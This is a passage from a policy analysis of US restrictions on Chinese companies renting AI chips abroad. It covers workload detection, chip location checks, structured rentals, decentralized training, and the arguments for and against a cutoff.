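Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and then retrained their detector on them. The detector caught every disguise it had been trained on. It did worst against someone who had studied an earlier version, so a provider would have to keep its detector secret and update it often. Training on several chips at once was harder to disguise. The detector caught at least 99.6% of those runs, partly because of the traffic between the chips, although the largest run used only eight chips.

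Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. Only one of the eight kinds that Kimpson and colleagues simulated worked well against their detector, and in small test runs its most effective version needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. A developer that had to rent nearly twice as many chips to hide a run would lose much of the benefit of renting them.

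A meter that runs all day covers 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period means about three false alarms a day at a site with no disguised run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the periods before raising an alarm, which cut the rate to about one false alarm per thousand site-days and still caught most disguised runs.

How useful these methods are depends on who controls the instrument. Anyone who controls a machine's software can forge the readings from its chip counters, and this includes tenants of bare machines, who install their own operating systems. The provider would need tamper-resistant counters that it could read independently. An outside probe avoids this problem, but an inspector has to enter the building and fit it to the machines. A site meter is the easiest to install, but the simulation assumed that one job used about 90% of the AI power, so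 the method may not find one tenant among many. The meter also works by detecting a regular rhythm, and large batches of inference can have a rhythm similar to that of training.

The difference between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could come to look more alike to a detector, and training already includes a good deal of inference. To check ByteDance's use of the exemption, a provider would need to distinguish a recommendation system from a chatbot, which none of the three studies tried to do.

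A provider could instead make training impractical. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes capping the network traffic into and out of each rack so that the rack can answer users' requests but cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run. This would suit a license that permits only inference, as long as the tenant could not bypass the cap.

### Where the chips are

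A server can estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key unique to it, so that no other machine can answer in its place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, there and back, it is at most 500 kilometers away, perhaps in Johor or Batam. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so the method can confirm that a chip is still in the region but cannot prove that it has left.

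*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a successful basic prototype of location verification on H100s. Nvidia has built its own version, which could indicate the country a chip is in, and has demonstrated it privately, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. TechInformed reported that Nvidia planned to offer the feature first for Blackwell chips, which have stronger security functions than earlier generations. Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* presents the software as an optional service for monitoring the health of a data center's chips.

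Smugglers have no reason to install optional software, but the Chip Security Act would make the Secretary of Commerce require location checks on exported advanced chips. The bill, one of three chip bills that Congress may add to the defense package, was approved unanimously by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. It requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, but doesn't specify which ones. If the checks were compulsory, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit when a chip stopped responding, though chips that are broken or in storage don't respond either.

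According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies there are any. A compulsory location check would probably make Beijing more suspicious and give it another argument for domestic chips.

Location checks would have helped in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia could not find about 50,000 processors. They help much less with rentals, because a check on a Blackwell chip in Johor returns the same location whether a Malaysian university or ByteDance is using it.

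### Staying below the threshold everywhere

Each provider knows only about its own customers. A company that rents nine-tenths of the permitted amount from each of ten providers has nine times that amount in total, and none of the ten has any reason to report it. This resembles what banks call structuring, in which customers split up large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

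How a developer could evade a limit depends on what it measures. A developer could stay under a limit on total operations, such as Egan and Heim's, by training a model partway with one provider and continuing with another. BIS's limit applies to the chips available at one time, so a large job moved from one provider to the next would exceed it at each one. A developer could still avoid that limit by making several small rentals at the same time. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record both computing speed and total operations.

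*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report large jobs to a central body, which would add them up. The reports could identify customers by code numbers instead of names. Seferis and Fist do not expect to make secret training impossible, but they would be satisfied if it took three years or more, because frontier AI would have advanced by then.

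Their argument assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training and that each of them knows its customers. The first assumption fits the largest American providers better than the market where Chinese companies rent. Indosat, Datasection, Aolani, Megaspeed, GMI Cloud and Oracle have all appeared in reported deals or plans, and many more companies could supply several hundred chips. Adding up a customer's use by code number also works only if every provider traces its tenant to the same parent company. The developer in the hard drive case, which used two different companies to rent in Malaysia, might have appeared in such a system as two unrelated customers.

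*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends also monitoring customers below the threshold. Besides revealing customers who split large jobs to stay under the threshold, this could show whether a country was sending its smaller jobs abroad to free its own chips for training. It would also cover many more ordinary customers and so produce more false alarms.

### Training across distant sites

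To train one large model on scattered rentals, a company has to make them work together despite slow links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a large company links its own distant clusters, from decentralized training, in which many participants cooperate over the internet with nobody in overall control. A sanctioned developer with small rentals in several countries would fall between the two, with central control but possibly only ordinary internet connections.

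The largest decentralized run as of March 2026 was *Covenant-72B* (2026), which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The participants exchanged compressed updates only occasionally, and the model was competitive with models of similar scale trained on ordinary clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the run at 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about a seventh of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth of that used for Grok 4. Rahman also estimates, through modeling, that spreading training over ordinary internet links roughly triples its cost.

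In July, *Agora* (2026) reported a training run that anyone with a suitable chip could join. It reached 63% of the efficiency of a comparable H100 cluster and kept up its speed while participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. But its combined capacity was only about that of 40 H100s, judging by its throughput of about 170,000 tokens a second and 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of capacity. The 37% loss of efficiency at that scale is weak evidence of the loss on thousands of chips.

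Companies with fast private links can do much more. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023. Microsoft, Google and others are now building linked sites that each use about a gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a ten-gigawatt run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites to several gigawatts first.

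For a developer without such links, needing a single cluster is still a considerable obstacle to frontier training. Every public training run over the internet has used at least several hundred times less computing power than the largest known runs. But those runs were small partly because the participants had few chips, so their size does not show a technical limit. The obstacle is already much smaller for models like the best Chinese ones of 2024. BIS's decision to count linked data centers as one site solves part of the problem, if providers can recognize the links.

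### Customers' privacy and providers' incentives

Providers can count chips and hours without learning much about a customer's business. A rival who obtained detailed readings from each machine could work out when a developer was training a new model and how large it was. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which encrypts the work so that even the provider cannot inspect it. Identity checks involve the home addresses and identity numbers of directors and owners. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, so a German data center might break European law by passing such details to BIS.

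The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. According to *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, a provider may count as a government agent if it has no reason of its own to monitor customers' data. Usage figures may get less protection than encrypted content, so bills and chip counts are probably the legally safest records to use, as well as the hardest to falsify.

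Checks by providers also work only if the providers want to find violations. A cloud company that identifies its biggest customer as a front for a Chinese developer loses that customer's revenue, possibly to a competitor that asked fewer questions. Heim and colleagues worry most about providers that are closely tied to an AI developer or are the same company, because provider and developer then both profit from a false report. For example, if Alibaba obtained chips for its own data center in Malaysia, it would be both the provider and the developer under most suspicion.

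Proposed measures include spot checks, a register of chip sales and transfers, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licenses for compute providers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful against front companies, since data center staff often know who is really giving the instructions. Providers could also share information about suspicious customers, but because these companies compete with one another, Egan and Heim recommend that the government first explain how much providers may share without breaking antitrust law.

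## Arguments for cutting off rented compute and for leaving it open

Even if providers could identify every Chinese tenant, a government would still have to decide whether to turn them away. Tan set out most of the arguments on both sides in May 2026. BIS issued the US rule six months later, and several of the arguments look different as a result.

### Renting and owning

Supporters of restrictions first argue that the rules should treat rented and owned chips consistently. A rented chip does the same computation as an owned one, and the tenant keeps the model it trains. If it is dangerous for ByteDance to buy 36,000 Blackwells, it is hard to see why it should be free to rent them for five years. BIS makes a similar argument, calling its rule "a logical extension of existing controls" because Chinese companies already needed a license to own such chips abroad. Representative John Moolenaar,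 who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

But the US could also treat sales and rentals alike by allowing more chip sales, as it did in January 2026 when it loosened restrictions on selling H200s to China. The consistency argument is therefore much stronger for Blackwells, which BIS normally refuses to license for China, than for H200s.

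Renting chips is also not quite equivalent to owning them. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require chips on hand, whereas the cloud is good enough for training models and analyzing intelligence. This difference offers little protection, because a renter can train a model on rented chips in Johor and then run it on its own.

### Scarce compute and military use

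A cutoff is worthwhile only if Chinese developers need the compute. In February 2026 four advocates of tighter controls, including Chris McGuire, wrote to Senate leaders in support of the Remote Access Security Act. Their letter, published by the AI policy group ARI (2026), cites a Tencent vice president who said limited chips and computing resources were the company's most severe problem in developing AI. It also mentions iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that the US had sanctioned over human rights abuses and that used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. Iflytek's access is harder for supporters of rentals to defend than Tencent's, because the US had sanctioned iFlytek by name.

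The shortage is real, though estimates of how far a cutoff would set back Chinese models run to months, not years.

The letter's military argument is weaker. It cites research by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that close to three-quarters of the suppliers in thousands of the Chinese military's AI-related contracts were civilian companies without state ownership ties. This doesn't show what share of China's civilian AI companies supply the military. If, hypothetically, 300 of 400 suppliers were civilian companies and China had 4,000 such AI companies, only 7.5% of them would be supplying the military. The finding also doesn't show how many of the contracts involved a model that needed thousands of rented chips.

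Still, a cutoff could do little to keep a finished model from the military, because one supplier is enough to pass it on and the military can download an open-weight model without any supplier. A cutoff would therefore reduce the military risk mainly by slowing the development of the best Chinese models.

Some supporters also want to protect American AI companies from competition. They argue that rented American chips help Chinese developers match American models sooner and more cheaply, and then take the American companies' customers. This may well be true, but it is an awkward reason to give Malaysia for a rule that BIS justifies on national security grounds.

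### Rentals and the value of a chip license

Cutting off rentals could also strengthen the US in negotiations. Tan says the Trump administration secured continued access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending an expansion of US export controls. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has less reason to want a license for H200s, so stopping the rentals should make the license more valuable.

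That depends on Beijing wanting the chips, but it discouraged H200 imports for most of 2026. Perhaps it could do so because Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad. If so, Chinese officials should want H200s more as rentals become harder to get. Nobody can test this while Nvidia is not shipping H200s.

Using the rule for bargaining also conflicts somewhat with using it for security. A restriction is useful in a trade only if the US is willing to give it up, and giving it up restores the tenants' access to the chips. The US made this kind of concession in the 2025 truce with BIS's rule on affiliates of listed companies. Before the November 2026 summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, an eToro analyst described the new chip rules as a possible "fresh bargaining chip" in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

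### Whether Washington could switch a tenant off

Defenders of rentals argue that renting gives the US leverage, because a provider can cut off a customer's access, whereas the US cannot turn off a chip it has sold to China. It might therefore be better to let Chinese developers depend on rented chips and cut them off only if their AI becomes more threatening. Tan describes this as a tool the US could use quickly.

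Cutting off rented compute works only if the provider obeys. Oracle did when it ended its lease to Tencent, but a Malaysian cloud company that already has all the chips it needs has less to fear from Washington.

Cutting off rented compute also requires identifying who rents it. After the November rule took effect, Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of data centers' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst at MBSB Research said that confidentiality agreements bound most operators, and that those renting out only space and power may not know who uses the chips. Malaysia is introducing disclosure requirements, which would make a future cutoff easier.

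A tenant that loses access can also keep its partly trained model. Developers save copies of a model's parameters throughout a training run in case machines fail. If a provider cuts off a tenant on day 60 of a 100-day run, and the tenant has been saving copies on its own computers, it still has a model with 60% of its training and can finish the run on other chips.

Advance notice further weakens the threat of a cutoff. BIS allowed 90 days to get licenses for existing rentals. In that time, a cluster as large as the one Aolani planned for ByteDance could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization, more than half the number used to train Grok 4. The US could instead demand an immediate cutoff, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but Anthropic is an American company and could turn off its own service.

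The ability to cut off rented compute gives the most leverage over a company that serves users from rented chips, because its service would fail within minutes. The leverage is also fairly strong over a developer that needs the same cluster for its next model. It is weakest in the scenario that defenders of this argument usually have in mind, where a Chinese developer has just trained an alarming model. The argument implies that Chinese companies should rent from American providers, preferably in the United States.

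### Intelligence and timing

American providers would also be more useful for spying. US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. These companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, but they have the technical ability to do so. Tan suggests that agencies might learn how far Chinese developers have progressed, but leaves open whether this is worth the security risk.

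Monitoring the rentals that journalists have found probably yields little valuable intelligence. Most of the providers were not American, and a developer that expects surveillance can keep its most sensitive work in its own country. But outsiders cannot know what intelligence agencies see.

Another argument for restraint is that the US can use a rental cutoff effectively only once, because Chinese companies would then arrange their business so that another cutoff could not hurt them. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that these companies were already trying to lock in overseas capacity before the November rule.

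BIS can legally use the restriction more than once, since it can loosen the rule by granting licenses, but it cannot easily undo the changes developers make in response. A developer that has spent a year rewriting its training software for Huawei chips may not come back when access is restored.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because Chinese developers train more models on rented chips every year and a cutoff will matter less as China's own chips improve. Whether November 2026 was too early depends mostly on how soon Chinese chips can replace the rented ones, which is very uncertain.

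### Nvidia's case and China's own chips

Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal, which credits Gizmodo. Nvidia argues more broadly that access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology, because engineers who write software for its chips find it hard to switch. On this view, companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips become customers for Huawei.

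Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the US does best when American technology underlies the world's AI infrastructure (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. These principles conflict on rentals. The clusters ByteDance rents in Malaysia run on American technology, but American companies cannot use those chips while ByteDance is renting them.

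Nvidia has an interest in selling to as many customers as possible, though that does not make the argument wrong. But Beijing was pushing companies toward domestic chips well before the rule, so the rule only adds to that pressure.

Chinese chips are already scarce, so the extra demand from a cutoff would change little at first. Over several years, steady orders would help Huawei pay for new designs and lead more engineers to learn its software. This drawback would therefore come later than the cutoff's benefit, and it will matter less to anyone who expects the next two years of AI to be decisive.

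Nvidia is helping to enforce the policy. Besides capping its partners' Chinese business, it now requires them to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's job was to comply fully with whatever policy the government chose.

### What host countries stand to lose

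Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In the worst case estimated by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That estimate assumes data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed.

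That is a modest loss for an economy that grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. Later projects could suffer more. Three days before BIS announced the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled.

Tan had predicted diplomatic objections, but the public response has been mild. Malaysia's second finance minister said, "We will comply", and its trade minister said the rules would give investors clear direction. Singapore said it was exploring how its companies could get "trusted access", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore's government also said it did not condone companies using their Singapore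 connections to get around other countries' laws.

These governments have a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment, because American cloud companies are exempt from the new license for the five countries. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that the requirement would also affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips. He expected delays of months for new projects. Projects that rent from American cloud companies would have less trouble, which would benefit those companies.

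Some analysts worry that such burdens will push host countries toward Chinese suppliers. Seer and Tseng's *Courting the “compute neutrals”* describes Malaysia as a country that wants business from both sides, and urges Washington to pair enforcement with an offer of partnership. But Malaysia's behavior has so far lent little support to this worry. In May 2025 it backed away from a plan to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its national AI project after BIS issued new guidance. Chinese suppliers also have few AI chips to spare for export.

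This could change if Huawei gets more chips and American licenses remain slow. But the risk comes mainly from the license requirement for the five countries, because it affects buyers with no Chinese customers. BIS could drop that requirement and still restrict large Chinese tenants.

### Retaliation

China's government objects that the US is interfering in trade between Chinese companies and third countries. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" is fair, since BIS is telling a Malaysian company whom it may serve in Malaysia. The US government responds that the chips depend on American technology and came with conditions.

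Beijing also tries to influence what companies do abroad. When BIS warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, China's Commerce Ministry said anyone who implemented the US measures might be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. If the ministry issued a similar warning about US limits on rentals, a cloud company with business in both countries would risk breaking Chinese law by following US rules.

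Minerals are the more serious threat. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in response to tighter chip controls. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025 China responded to the affiliates rule with broad restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, of which it makes 93%. The US then suspended the rule, and China suspended many of its restrictions.

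This precedent supports the claim that export controls can provoke retaliation and that retaliation can work. But China was also responding to high US tariffs, so it is less clear what the affiliates rule alone provoked.

The remote access rule is a newer test. BIS announced it on November 16, 2026, and the next day China's Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi then hosted Trump in Shenzhen. On November 24, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, which was due to expire on November 27, to January 27, 2027.

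In *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggested that Beijing was holding back because it saw the restrictions as a product of divisions within the Trump administration and regarded Trump as its best hope of stopping more. New controls on rare earths would have wrecked the truce.

The extension is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for US military use remained in force. The wider trade truce expires on January 10 and the minerals suspension on January 27, both before the February 17 deadline for licensing existing rentals, so Beijing can threaten to let them lapse while BIS is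 still deciding how strictly to treat Chinese tenants.

If China does retaliate, it may be hard to tell how much the rule contributed. On November 25 Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which could provoke the same response. Supporters of the rule can also reply that a government that abandons a control whenever China threatens to restrict mineral exports will end up with few controls. That argument is weaker for the US because it does not yet have enough other suppliers.

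### Banning all use or only large training runs

Many objections depend on how much a government restricts. A total ban would cut off a Chinese hospital that rents eight chips to study X-rays, while a limit on training would affect only developers of large models.

| Policy | Chinese customers who keep access | What the provider has to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all use | None | Who the customer is | Many harmless users lose access |
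| Limit on large rentals, as in the November 2026 rule | Small users and recommendation systems | Who the customer is and how many chips it uses | Large civilian services lose access too |
| Limit on large training runs | Everyone except developers of large models | The same, plus what the chips are doing | Renting for inference frees chips at home for training |

The November rule is closer to a limit on training than to a total ban, because few university groups or hospitals need anywhere near 758 H100s. In practice it has affected smaller users too, because chip sellers have told some providers to drop all their Chinese customers. A Chinese research group renting 20 chips can lose them even though BIS does not object to the rental.

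If a cutoff delays Chinese models, universities in other countries that study them will have to wait too. Chinese developers usually publish their models' parameters, and Huang told the Senate that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety.

A limit on training alone would avoid most of this harm but would be easier to get around. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips in China and uses half of them to answer users' requests. If it rents 10,000 chips abroad for that work, it can use all 20,000 at home for training without training anything abroad. BIS's rule prevents this by counting chips regardless of use, and its preamble mentions running advanced models as well as training them.

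Tan suggests a compromise in which BIS would examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. Which rentals this would cover depends on the definition of "frontier". Matching Grok 4's training run in 100 days at 40% utilization would take about 146,000 H100s, so a threshold based on the largest American models would exclude nearly every reported Chinese rental. The rough estimates for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro imply only about 4,000 to 9,000 H100s for the same period.

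A threshold of 4,000 H100s would exempt many more civilian users than the current one. But a developer using slightly fewer chips could train for a year and perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the high estimate for either Chinese model. BIS's much lower threshold allows less training without a license, but it also requires licenses for many customers who don't intend to train a frontier model.
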